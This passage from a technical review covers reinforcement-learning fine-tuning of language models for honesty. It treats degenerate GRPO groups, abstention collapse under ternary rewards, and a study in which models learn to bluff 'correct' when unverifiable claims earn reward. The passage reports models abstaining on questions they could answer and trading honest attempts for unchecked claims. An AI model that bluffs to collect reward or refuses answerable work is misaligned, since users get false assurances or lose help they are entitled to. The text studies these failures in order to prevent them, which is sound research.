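Dropping the degenerate groups without replacing them gave 67.1%, a gain of two points. These runs had no KL penalty, so those groups already contributed nothing to the update. Dropping them can only change the number by which the code divides the total, and therefore the step size. The gain may come from that change or from noise.

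Che and colleagues prove that dynamic sampling cannot change what the reward teaches. Let $q$ be the chance that a group has mixed rewards, and let $u$ be the average update from such a group. Ordinary GRPO spends $G$ responses on a group and gets an average update of $q\,u$. Dynamic sampling has to sample $1/q$ groups on average to find a usable one, so it spends $G/q$ responses and gets $u$. The expected update per sampled response is the same in both cases:

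$$\frac{q\,u}{G}=\frac{u}{G/q}$$

Dynamic sampling therefore takes fewer, larger steps in the same average direction, which may be bad for honesty. When the reward depends only on correctness, only groups that contain a right answer directly affect abstention, and they discourage it. For a question that the model gets right 5% of the time, dynamic sampling collects about three times as many of these groups per step. The model therefore learns to stop saying "I don't know" in fewer steps, although this doesn't take fewer sampled responses.

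The proof covers only the expected update from the reward. It omits noise and the optimizer's behavior, which may explain why DAPO scored higher with dynamic sampling. Che and colleagues confirmed the result to six significant figures by listing all possible groups. They could not compare the two methods on a real model because so many groups were degenerate that dynamic sampling reached its limit on new samples at the first step. Practical implementations also have such a limit, so training stalls when mixed groups become too rare.

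Dynamic sampling weakens the KL penalty per sampled response, because the penalty acts once per step and dynamic sampling takes fewer steps for the same number of responses. If the model attempts an answer only once in 1,000 samples, about one in 125 groups of eight contains an attempt, so the penalty is about 125 times weaker per response. DAPO has no KL penalty, so this affects only developers who combine dynamic sampling with one.

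### Sampling more responses

Larger groups are less often degenerate, but doubling the group size only halves the success rate below which most groups are degenerate. For the same number of responses, going from groups of eight to groups of 64 covers an eighth as many prompts and raises the expected mean-centered update by 12.5%, from 7/8 to 63/64 of its full size. The gain is larger with standard-deviation normalization, since in groups of eight a prompt with a 5% success rate gets only 54% of the update it would get in a large group. He et al. saw diminishing returns from larger groups and recommend groups of six to eight.

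AERO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, samples eight responses per question. If all are wrong, it samples two more at a time until one is right or the budget runs out. The extra sampling raised the share of questions with at least one right answer by 26%. AERO also trains on fewer of the responses, and the two changes together cut training compute by about 48% with equal or slightly better accuracy.

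Under a correctness-only reward, this extra sampling would probably make a model less willing to abstain. If it adds a lucky right answer to a group that had none, any abstention in that group scores below the mean. A ternary reward, which scores abstentions between right and wrong answers, would avoid this on questions where wrong answers still far outnumber right ones.

### Adding invented scores or deliberate mistakes

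He et al. propose a fix that needs less compute, Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO). When every response in a group scores the same, AVSPO adds invented scores to the group before calculating the advantages. These scores have no text attached, so they only shift the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the method adds four scores to a group of eight. If all eight real responses are right, the added scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and each real response gets an advantage of +0.62. If all eight are wrong, the added scores lie between 0.025 and 0.1, and each real response gets −0.62.

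AVSPO beat GRPO by about 4 to 6 points on average across seven benchmarks, for all six models. But GRPO was a weak baseline, because it sometimes made models worse. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 89.2% of GSM8K before training, 71.8% after GRPO and 77.4% after AVSPO, so part of AVSPO's advantage came from lowering accuracy less than GRPO did.

He et al. also report that AVSPO cut the rate of degenerate groups by about 60%, which is hard to accept as stated. When they added scores only to groups in which every response was right, the share of those groups fell from 15.2% to 4.2%, yet reinforcing right answers should make them more common. Most likely, they counted groups after adding the invented scores, in which case the drop mostly measures how often the method added scores.

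In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on groups in which every response was correct. They trained two Qwen3 models on about 4,300 problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts. One method added zeros to the group's scores. Another told the model to write incorrect solutions and put two of them in each group of eight. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

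| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Three zeros added to the scores | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Right solutions with the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Right opening, continued to a wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Solutions written to be wrong | 31.5 | 41.2 |

The larger model did worse with added zeros than with GRPO, at every number of zeros Yang and colleagues tried. All the correct solutions get the same positive advantage, so the update reinforces whatever the model wrote, good or bad. Yang and colleagues conclude that making the advantage larger does not make it more informative. Changing only the final answer also did badly, because it penalizes sound reasoning. Solutions written to be wrong contain actual mistakes, which the update can discourage. The gain was smaller on an 8-billion-parameter Llama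 model, from 25.0 to 25.6.

None of these experiments involved abstention or refusal, where invented scores could backfire. Abstaining earns 0 under a ternary reward, and AVSPO treats a group whose best score is 0 as a group of failures. If all eight responses abstained, AVSPO would push the model away from abstaining, even on a question it could not answer correctly. If all eight complied with a harmful request, AVSPO would at least make those responses less likely. But the group would contain no refusal to reinforce, so the lost probability could go to any other response, including a compliant one worded differently.

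Adding deliberate mistakes looks more promising for refusals. A developer could add a compliant answer to a group of refusals so that the update makes such answers less likely. But the added answer would have to resemble the model's real lapses, and one written on instruction may not.

Another way to get a nonzero advantage is to subtract the mean reward of the whole batch instead of the group's mean. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation isn't enough, because subtracting the group's mean has already made every advantage 0. With the batch's mean, if half the responses in the batch earn 1 and the rest 0, each response in an all-wrong group gets −0.5 before any division. An attempt at a hard question is then compared with answers to easy ones, and an abstention on the hard question also gets −0.5. The average incentive is the same as with the group's mean, because adding the same constant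 to every advantage in a group has no effect on average, but individual updates are noisier.

### Inserting a reference solution

If the model never shows the right behavior, a developer can add an example of it to the group. Liu, Dhole and colleagues tried this in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), using problems where honesty means answering only if the conclusion follows from the premises. Each problem gives a chain of statements relating the prices of dishes and asks for one price. They removed a necessary statement from half the problems, so the right answer to those is "Unknown."

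Before training, the three Qwen models solved fewer than 1% of the answerable problems. At that rate, every response would score the same in about 95% of groups of eight. After plain GRPO, all three models answered "Unknown" to every problem, so they scored 100% on the unanswerable problems and 0% on the answerable ones.

The models probably learned to say "Unknown" everywhere because it earned a reward on unanswerable problems, while almost nothing earned one on answerable problems. Once every response to an answerable problem was "Unknown," all of them would have been wrong and scored the same, so group normalization would have produced no update to correct the habit.

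Liu and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, inserts a correct worked solution into every group and treats it as one of the model's own responses. In a group of eight where the other seven responses are wrong, the solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong response gets −0.38. Liu and colleagues prove that this adds a term like supervised fine-tuning to the GRPO update. The table gives accuracy on answerable problems, then on unanswerable ones.

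| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8% / 100% | 4% / 32% | 33% / 100% |
| GRPO | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| ANCHOR | 39% / 92% | 23% / 98% | 99% / 99% |
| GRPO on easier problems first | 99% / 89% | 0% / 100% | 95% / 99% |
| Easier problems first, then ANCHOR | 98% / 100% | 29% / 97% | 99% / 100% |

ANCHOR did better than both supervised fine-tuning and fine-tuning followed by GRPO, which solved at most 23% of the answerable problems. Comparison with the model's own failures therefore seems to help in a way that copying solutions does not.

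For the 3-billion-parameter model, starting with easier problems worked much better than ANCHOR. Starting this way avoids degenerate groups by using problems the model can sometimes solve, but the results depend heavily on how difficult those problems are. The easier problems had five dishes, compared with 15 in the target set. When Liu and colleagues used eight dishes instead of five, the 3-billion-parameter model failed to learn at either stage, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned faster.

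In a second task, the model had to determine whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules. Accuracy rose from 50% to 78%, from 61% to 83% and from 78% to 86% when ANCHOR was used instead of GRPO. The answer is always yes or no, so this task is a weaker test of abstention than the price problems.

Unlike dynamic sampling, inserting a solution changes the expected update, because it adds a response that the model might never have sampled. The same method could add a refusal to a group where every response complies with a harmful request. Inserting a solution doesn't help when every response is already correct, because it earns the same reward as the others.

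The method also depends on the right example to insert. Liu and colleagues generated their problems with a program, so they knew which ones had an answer and how to reach it. For a factual question that the model can't answer, inserting the correct answer would train it to output a fact it hadn't learned, and would give any abstention in the group a negative advantage. Inserting "I don't know" avoids both problems, but only if the developer can tell which questions the model can't answer.

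## How training can end in abstaining from everything

A ternary reward is meant to make a model abstain only when it is likely to be wrong. In several experiments, models learned to abstain on every question, including questions they could answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* gives the most detailed account of how this happens. Its full-model experiments used RLOO, so the collapse doesn't depend on dividing by the group's standard deviation.

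### The answering gate

Suppose that a model answers a question with probability $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$ and otherwise abstains. Che and colleagues call this choice a gate. At $v=2$ the model answers 88% of the time, at $v=0$ half the time and at $v=-5$ less than 1% of the time. If an answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns $m=p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average. Abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is $\sigma(v)\,m$, and its slope is

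$$\sigma'(v)\,m,\qquad\text{where}\quad \sigma'(v)=\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))$$

The factor $\sigma'(v)$ is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. When the model rarely answers, training has very few answers to learn from.

The KL anchor pulls the model back toward the reference model, whose gate is at $v_0$, but the pull becomes very weak when the model almost never answers. This is because the pull, $-\beta\,\sigma'(v)(v-v_0)$, contains the same factor $\sigma'(v)$. If the reference model answers 88% of the time and $\beta=0.01$, the pull toward answering is 0.005 when the trained model answers half the time, and about 0.00001 when it answers one time in 10,000.

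Adding the two forces gives $\sigma'(v)\,[m-\beta(v-v_0)]$, so they balance at $v=v_0+m/\beta$. If answering loses 0.5 on average, the balance point is $v=-48$, where the answer rate is about $10^{-21}$. The anchor sets a lower limit on the answer rate, but the limit is so low that nobody would ever see the model answer.

This analysis applies to an exact KL penalty or one subtracted from the reward, as in Che and colleagues' experiments. GRPO's own penalty instead exerts a pull of $\beta(x-1)$ on each sampled token, which averages to $\beta(\sigma(v_0)-\sigma(v))$ over samples and doesn't vanish. But the model is pulled toward answering only when it samples an answer. At an answer rate of one in 10,000, about one in every 1,250 groups of eight contains an answer, and $x$ is then near 8,800. Common limits on update size would remove most of the resulting large update.

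### Three conditions for collapse

A vanishing gradient alone doesn't stop a model from answering questions it knows. If every question had its own gate, training would push each gate in the right direction, however slowly. Che and colleagues prove that with a weak anchor, such a model would follow Chow's rule almost exactly. Collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses reward on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
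- The questions share parameters, so making the model abstain on one question also makes it abstain on others.
- Abstention is an action that the model samples during training, so abstaining removes the answer that could have earned a reward.

Their training mixture for full models shows how the first two conditions combine. Hard questions, which the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, made up 80% of the mixture. Easy questions, which it got right at least 90% of the time, made up the other 20%. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5, which puts the threshold for answering at 0.82. With typical accuracies of 25% and 95%, answering a hard question loses 3.13 on average and answering an easy one gains 0.73. Since hard questions are four times as common, their combined push on a shared parameter is about 17 times as strong. The model stops answering the easy questions too, although the best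 policy would be to answer only those.

Che and colleagues' remedy removes the third condition by having the model answer every question during training and report its confidence.

### Why the reward rises while the model stops answering

In this mixture, answering every question earns an average reward of about −2.4 per question, while abstaining earns 0. Each step toward abstention therefore raises the average reward, and the training curve looks like steady improvement until it levels off at zero.

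The speed follows from the gate. When answers are rare, $\sigma(v)$ is close to $e^v$, and the average loss is $L=De^v$, where $D$ is the average loss from answering. In the simplest case, $v$ falls at the rate $L$, so

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-L^2,\qquad L\approx\frac{1}{t}$$

Each tenfold reduction in the loss therefore takes ten times as many steps. Che and colleagues prove this law, up to logarithmic factors, for their four-parameter gate.

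Dividing by the group's standard deviation speeds up the collapse. The push then shrinks only with the square root of the answer rate, which gives $L\approx1/t^2$ until the model answers about once per group. Below that rate, $L$ returns to $1/t$ decay, with an effective penalty of 1. In a simulation with groups of 256, the fitted exponents were −1.49 without the division and −2.50 with it. Both are steeper than the predicted −1 and −2, which Che and colleagues attribute to the limited length of the run, but they differ by 1.01, close to the predicted difference of 1.

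The collapse can be temporary. The few remaining answers gradually shift toward questions that earn a positive reward, and the average reward eventually becomes positive. In the main simulation, this took about 11,500 steps. When the model always chose the more likely option between answering and abstaining, it took at least 30,000 steps to answer anything.

This slow recovery depends on the assumption that the confidence signal the gate responds to has a limited range. When Che and colleagues removed the limit, the simulated model recovered within about 10,000 steps and reached the best possible score. Their proof doesn't cover ordinary transformers, so whether they collapse has to be tested by experiment.

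### Collapse in full language models

In the runs mentioned earlier, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped answering questions it could answer correctly. Its first token determined whether it answered or abstained, so Che and colleagues could directly measure the probability that it would answer. They tracked this probability on 500 easy trivia questions held out of training.

Within ten steps, the median answer probability on these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, and at least 432 of the 500 questions stayed reliably above Chow's threshold at every check.

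The control runs used the same random numbers and kept the KL penalty, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. In these runs, the median stayed at 1.000 at every check. This is strong evidence that training on the hard questions made the model abstain on the easy ones through shared parameters.

By the end of the collapsed runs, every response sampled on a test batch was an abstention, so the reward gradient was exactly 0. The anchor's gradient was below $2\times10^{-10}$. In the control run, the reward gradient was 108.

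A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10. Its answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to a median of 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The average was only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions it could answer. A developer who stopped training at step 6,000 would have seen no sign of the recovery.

These runs show that a full model can collapse, but the collapse happened within ten steps, which is too fast to compare with the $1/t$ law. The setup also made collapse more likely, because it combined many hard questions, a harsh penalty and a decision made before any reasoning.

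### Temporary over-abstention on logic puzzles

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, let the model reason before answering. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, using Dr. GRPO, which also leaves out the division. The runs differed only in the penalty λ, except that the run without a penalty also had a few different settings.

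With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the models learned to abstain selectively. They abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones, and gave wrong answers less than 2% of the time. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually abstained on everything.

The first condition fits this pattern. A model trained without a penalty solved 84% of the puzzles, just above the 83% threshold for λ = 5 but below the 91% and 95% thresholds for λ = 10 and 20. The match is approximate because 84% is the accuracy after training, and the model was presumably less accurate at the start. Overlong and badly formatted responses also received a penalty of half of λ, which made attempts riskier in the runs with large penalties.

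Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary spike as evidence that the model was learning where to answer and had not lost its ability. Che and colleagues' theory explains why the model could recover, as long as it still sampled some correct answers. The model trained with λ = 1 abstained on 19.5% of puzzles when asked once, but on only 0.5% when asked up to 64 times, and its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. It still occasionally answered most of the puzzles it abstained on when asked once, so training still had answers to reinforce.

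On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model did not collapse even at λ = 10, where it abstained 34% of the time. Its accuracy without a penalty was 88.6%, slightly below the threshold of 91%, so falling below the threshold does not guarantee a collapse, at least when the gap is small. However, these figures come from the checkpoints with the best validation reward, and selecting them this way would exclude any checkpoint that had stopped answering.

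### Abstaining before the model has improved

A model can also learn to abstain on questions that it would have learned to answer with more training. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this with GRPO and λ = 1 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Before training, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 41% of its attempts right, so abstaining was the better choice on average. Training with a correctness-only reward raised its accuracy to 56%. With the ternary reward, abstention rose quickly early in training, and the final model answered only 35% of the questions correctly.

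They trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups always encourage abstention, and they were the most common kind of group that affected it. Encouraging abstention is correct for questions whose answers the model will never learn, but early in training it also happens on questions the model could still learn to answer.

KARL sets the reward for abstaining according to whether any response in the group is right. If one is, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, and if none is, it earns the full reward. The first stage uses a correctness-only reward for part of the data, under which groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions produce no update. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward throughout.

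| Llama model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Correctness-only reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The KARL model scored higher than the ternary model even on the ternary reward, with 0.26 per question against 0.23. It answered 13 more questions per hundred, and about 60% of those additional answers were right, or 77% on a set of biomedical questions. The ternary model therefore abstained on many questions that were worth answering under its own reward, although some of KARL's gain may come from better knowledge.

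KARL also encourages less caution. When the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer, abstaining has a higher expected reward under KARL's group-dependent scheme only if the chance of answering correctly is below about 20%, compared with 50% under the ternary reward.

### Collapse in mazes, mathematics and games

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, show that the problem extends beyond answering "I don't know." They give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and $c$ for a safe fallback, so trying has the higher expected reward only when the chance of success is above $c$. In one task, a small neural network could try to solve a maze or walk to a nearby safe square. Every maze had a solution, and the network solved roughly 20% of them at the start.

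With RLOO and $c=0.1$, the network stopped using the safe square. With $c=0.2$, it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every value from 0.3 up, it went to the safe square every time. GRPO did the same at $c=0.4$, the only value tested. The outcome depended on whether the reward for the safe square exceeded the network's initial success rate, even though the network could have learned to solve more mazes.

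An entropy bonus didn't help. Success fell to zero at every strength tested, and the strongest bonus under RLOO produced only errors.

The same failure occurred in language models. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with RLOO and $c=0.4$ abstained on every problem in the training set, although it could reason before deciding. A 4-billion-parameter model playing Minesweeper with $c=0.5$ never won and never hit a mine. The listed settings for mathematics have no KL penalty, so collapse doesn't depend on that anchor.

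Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ that of an error. The slope of $\log p_S$ is the slope of $p_S$ divided by $p_S$, which cancels the vanishing factor. In practice, the method works mainly by punishing rare errors less. Take a group of eight with seven abstentions, with $c=0.4$ and the method's smoothing constant left out. If the eighth response is right, its advantage is +0.525, the same as with mean-centering. If it is wrong, its advantage shrinks from −0.35 to −0.05.

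GracefulRL therefore departs from Chow's rule when $p<c$. If a model can change only how often it answers, the best policy under the formula is to always answer when $p\ge c$ and to answer with probability $(1-c)/(1-p)$ otherwise. With $c=0.4$ and $p=0.2$, the model should answer 75% of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it should never answer.

Even so, the trained models were cautious. On the AIME competition, a 4-billion-parameter model made errors on 79.1% of problems when prompted to always answer and 8.9% when prompted to avoid guessing. Its success rate was only 3.1 points lower with the second prompt. In Minesweeper, models trained with GracefulRL won 77.4% of games, compared with 67.4% for those trained without a fallback reward.

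The method can still fail if no response in the group succeeds. At $c=0.8$, the maze network collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update but not with 64. Arora and colleagues prove that the exact gradient doesn't vanish, but a group of identical abstentions still produces no update.

Keeping the fallback reward below the model's current success rate caused the opposite failure in mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter model used the fallback about 30% of the time at first, then almost never after step 850. If attempting a problem earns more on average than the fallback, shared parameters can push a model to attempt everything.

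### Why published ternary-reward runs did not collapse

TruthRL and *TIAR* both reported fewer wrong answers without runaway abstention. Che and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of λ = 1, which the division leaves unchanged. They also suggest that selected questions or retrieved documents made the models accurate enough to avoid the first condition. They warn that a rising reward can be a sign of collapse.

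The second explanation holds up best. The table compares runs with λ = 1, where Chow's threshold is 50%.

| Run | Right among attempts before training | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen, medical questions | 71% | 16% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama, CRAG with documents | 53% | 24% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite, medical questions | 48% | 78% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama, Natural Questions | 41% | 54% |
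| Gao and colleagues, Qwen, Natural Questions | 34% | 83% |

Abstention was much higher in the three runs that started below 50% accuracy, so setting λ = 1 does not by itself prevent heavy abstention. Some of that abstention is appropriate, since a less accurate model should abstain more. None of the five models stopped answering completely, so the first condition predicts heavy abstention better than it predicts complete abstention.

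Many models would start below the threshold on hard questions. On AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark that also uses λ = 1, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025.

The first condition doesn't explain every case. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) repeated TruthRL's training with rewards of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for abstaining. When abstaining earned −1, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, they abstained far more often, even though answering then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right exceeds 5%. Raising the reward for abstaining further, up to 0, changed little.

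Standard-deviation normalization is a likely cause, because it gives a small reward gap between abstaining and answering wrongly as much weight as a large one. This happened with the search agents trained with λ = 0.1.

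## When a claim nobody can check pays better than an honest attempt

A reward can make a false claim the safe option, just as a harsh error penalty makes abstaining safe. Suppose a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the function fails, a program can run the function on that input and confirm the bug. Tests can't confirm "correct," because a function can pass them all and still have a bug. A model that earns reward for answering "correct" whenever the function passes the tests therefore also earns it when the function has a bug the tests miss.

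*Honesty Is a Race*, by Bottman and Oblomkov, examines when such a reward trains a model to bluff. The paper also contains the GSM8K abstention experiment described earlier.

### The bluffing threshold

When a function is buggy, bluffing by answering "correct" always gets a reward of $b$. An honest attempt, which answers "buggy" and gives a counterexample, gets $r$ if the counterexample works and 0 if it doesn't. If the counterexample works with probability $p$, the honest attempt's average reward is $pr$.

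In a group of $G$ responses with $k$ bluffs and $G-k$ attempts, the expected mean reward is $[kb+(G-k)pr]/G$. Subtracting it gives the expected mean-centered advantages:

$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{G-k}{G}\,(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{G}\,(pr-b)$$

Whatever the mix, training favors the honest attempt if $pr>b$ and the bluff if $pr<b$. This baseline rule is Chow's threshold with a bluff in place of abstention.

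With $b=0.6$ and $r=0.737$, a model whose attempts succeed 77% of the time gets an average reward of 0.567 by trying, which is less than it would get by bluffing. If its success rate is 87%, trying gives an average of 0.641, which is more than bluffing gives. The two options give equal average reward at a success rate of about 81%.

Even a fairly capable model can learn to bluff. Suppose four of the eight responses in a group bluff, three give a working counterexample and one gives a faulty one. The mean reward is 0.576, so each working counterexample gets an advantage of +0.161, each bluff +0.024 and the faulty one −0.576. Working counterexamples get the highest advantage, but the one failure pulls the average advantage for attempts down to −0.024.

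### Testing the rule in seven conditions

Most of the experiments used Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem gives some facts, some rules and a goal, and the model answers whether the goal follows. It writes a proof to show that the goal follows, or lists everything that does follow to show that the goal doesn't. A program checks the list.

A Datalog checker could require a proof for every answer of "derivable." Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded "derivable" without a proof at 0.6, so that it would work like "correct" in code. The Datalog task could then stand in for code while giving them an exact checker and as many problems as they needed. A failed proof of a true claim also earned 0.6, because the checker can't distinguish it from a bluff.

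The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with proofs two or three levels deep. They also tried "sharpened" versions, first trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. In the code experiments, two models judged short functions, half of which contained a deliberate bug. In the GSM8K experiment, "I don't know" earned the guaranteed reward, so the false claim was that the model didn't know the answer.

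Honesty here means the share of underivable problems, or buggy functions, that the model identifies as such. On GSM8K, it means the share of problems the model answers. A run survived if this share was at least 60% at the last evaluation and collapsed if it was at most 20%. The table gives the nearest tested values of $pr/b$ at which every run collapsed or every run survived, with $p$ measured before training.

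| Condition | $p$ | All collapsed at | All survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| GSM8K abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

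No run above 1 ended in collapse, so the rule works well as a safety margin. It is less exact as a boundary, since some runs slightly below 1 did not collapse and some code runs above 1 were still recovering when training stopped.

The evidence is also limited in places. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps. Most entries in the last two columns come from one run, and every code setting had only one. The Datalog and code models had learned to state their verdict first, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

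### Why some runs recovered below the threshold

The rule treats the success rate $p$ as fixed, but rewarding only valid attempts also trains the model to make better ones. While $p$ is below $b/r$, bluffs increasingly replace honest attempts, but the remaining attempts improve. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. If $p$ rises above $b/r$ while honest attempts are still common, they become more frequent again.

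To test this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, whether or not the supporting list was valid. The probability of a reward was set to the model's starting success rate, so the average reward was initially the same as with the checker. But under the lottery, producing valid lists more often did not increase the reward.

At $pr/b=0.95$, all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs collapsed. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while none of the nine lottery runs survived. A difference in survival this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. The four pairs at 0.95 provide nearly all of this evidence, since a four-to-none split alone would arise by chance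 1 time in 70.

The runs at 0.95 used the rewards from the worked example. Their success rate on fresh problems rose from 77% to 86% or 87%, high enough that attempting a problem earned more reward than bluffing. The improvement was mostly real. By the end, attempts in training succeeded 12 percentage points more often than the original model's, and only about one point of that gain came from attempting easier problems.

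Bottman and Oblomkov also simulated the race, using constants fitted to other runs. Before seeing the results for the three-level model at 0.92, they recorded a prediction that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three runs recovered, but the simple rule would have predicted this too, so this result is only weak evidence for the simulation. The simulation also predicted that these runs would stay more honest than the lottery runs, which was a better test. They did, ending at 20% to 47%, against 0.2% or less for the lottery runs.

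### The pull from prompts where the claim is true

Training also includes bug-free functions, for which "correct" is the right answer. Updates on these functions make the model more likely to answer "correct", and some of that increase carries over to buggy functions because the model uses the same parameters for both.

Let $h$ be the probability that the model calls a function buggy. A group's expected push toward "buggy" is proportional to $h(1-h)$ times the difference in average reward between the two verdicts. On a buggy function, that difference is $pr-b$. On a correct one it is $-b$, because no counterexample can work. Adding up the pushes gives the condition for a step to increase honesty:

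$$\frac{r}{b}\,\tilde p>1+\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{s\,c\,W_o}{b\,W_t}$$

Here $W_t$ and $W_o$ are the sums of $h(1-h)$ over the buggy and the correct functions, so functions count most when $h$ is near $1/2$, where the model is least certain. The rate $\tilde p$ is the success rate with the same weighting. The amount $c$ is the difference in reward between the right and the wrong verdict on correct functions, which is $b$ in the code task.

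The coupling $s$ measures how strongly an update on a correct function moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy function. It is 0 if the model's verdicts on correct and buggy functions move independently and 1 if they move together. For the Qwen code model, $W_o/W_t$ was 1.04 and $s$ was 0.89, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. The model's weighted success rate was a little below $p$, which puts the threshold for improving from the first step at $pr/b\approx2.1$.

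As the model becomes certain about correct functions, $W_o$ shrinks and $\kappa$ falls toward 0. A run whose $pr/b$ starts between 1 and $1+\kappa$ should therefore get worse before it gets better. At $pr/b=1.25$, the Qwen model identified 66% of buggy functions before training, 26% after ten steps and none by step 30. A developer who evaluated the run at that point would probably have abandoned it, but by step 100 it had recovered to 39%.

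To check the cause, Bottman and Oblomkov repeated the run without correct functions ($\kappa = 0$). The dip disappeared, and the model identified 92% of buggy functions after ten steps. But by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy, because the training examples that caused the early dip had also taught the model when "correct" was true.

The dip was much smaller on the two-level Datalog problems, where runs at 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% and then recovered. The formula predicts the direction of a step better than the timing of the turning point. It replaces the interaction between each pair of prompts with an average, and its predicted turning point was four to eight steps too early, even after allowing for the optimizer's momentum.

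### Paying too much for the honest verdict

The coupling works in the other direction too. If finding a bug pays very well, updates on buggy functions make the model say "buggy" about correct ones. With $s'$ as the coupling in that direction, this push wins when

$$\frac{r}{b}\,\tilde p>1+\frac{c\,W_o}{s'\,b\,W_t}$$

For both code models, this ceiling was about $pr/b=2.2$, barely above the level at which honesty improves from the first step. The table shows the share of functions each model judged correctly before training and at the last evaluation.

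| $pr/b$ | Qwen, buggy | Qwen, correct | Phi, buggy | Phi, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct functions buggy. This setting would look best if we measured only recall on buggy functions. Averaged over both kinds of function, the Qwen model scored 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. The Phi model scored 69.5%, 72% and 69.5%, in the same order. The best setting gained only about three points, which could be noise with one run each.

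Bottman and Oblomkov point to a similar side effect in work by Cheng and colleagues, who trained a model to resist agreeing with false mathematical statements. The share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%.

### Generous first, then cut

If training raises the success rate and lowers $\kappa$, a trained model should stay honest at an $r/b$ ratio that would have made the original model bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose starting with a high ratio and reducing it once the current success rate times the new $r/b$ exceeds 1.

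The two-level Datalog model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then at 0.95, with both ratios based on the original $p$. By the time of the switch, the model's success rate was 87%, so the new payoff still favored attempts. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps, without the deep dip seen in runs trained at 0.95 from the start.

The three-level model benefited more from sharpening, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. At a payoff that put the original model at 0.92 and the sharpened one at 1.07, three runs of the sharpened model ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for the original.

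However, the sharpened runs had 200 extra steps of training, and all three started from the same sharpened model. The sharpening reward also gave no credit for unproved claims and kept the models at least 90% honest throughout. A developer who could use it until the end of training would have no reason to switch to one that rewards bluffs. The schedule matters most where the reward can't avoid crediting unchecked claims, as in code, but Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test it there. On code, the ceiling would also limit how generous the first phase could be.

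### What a collapsed model still represents

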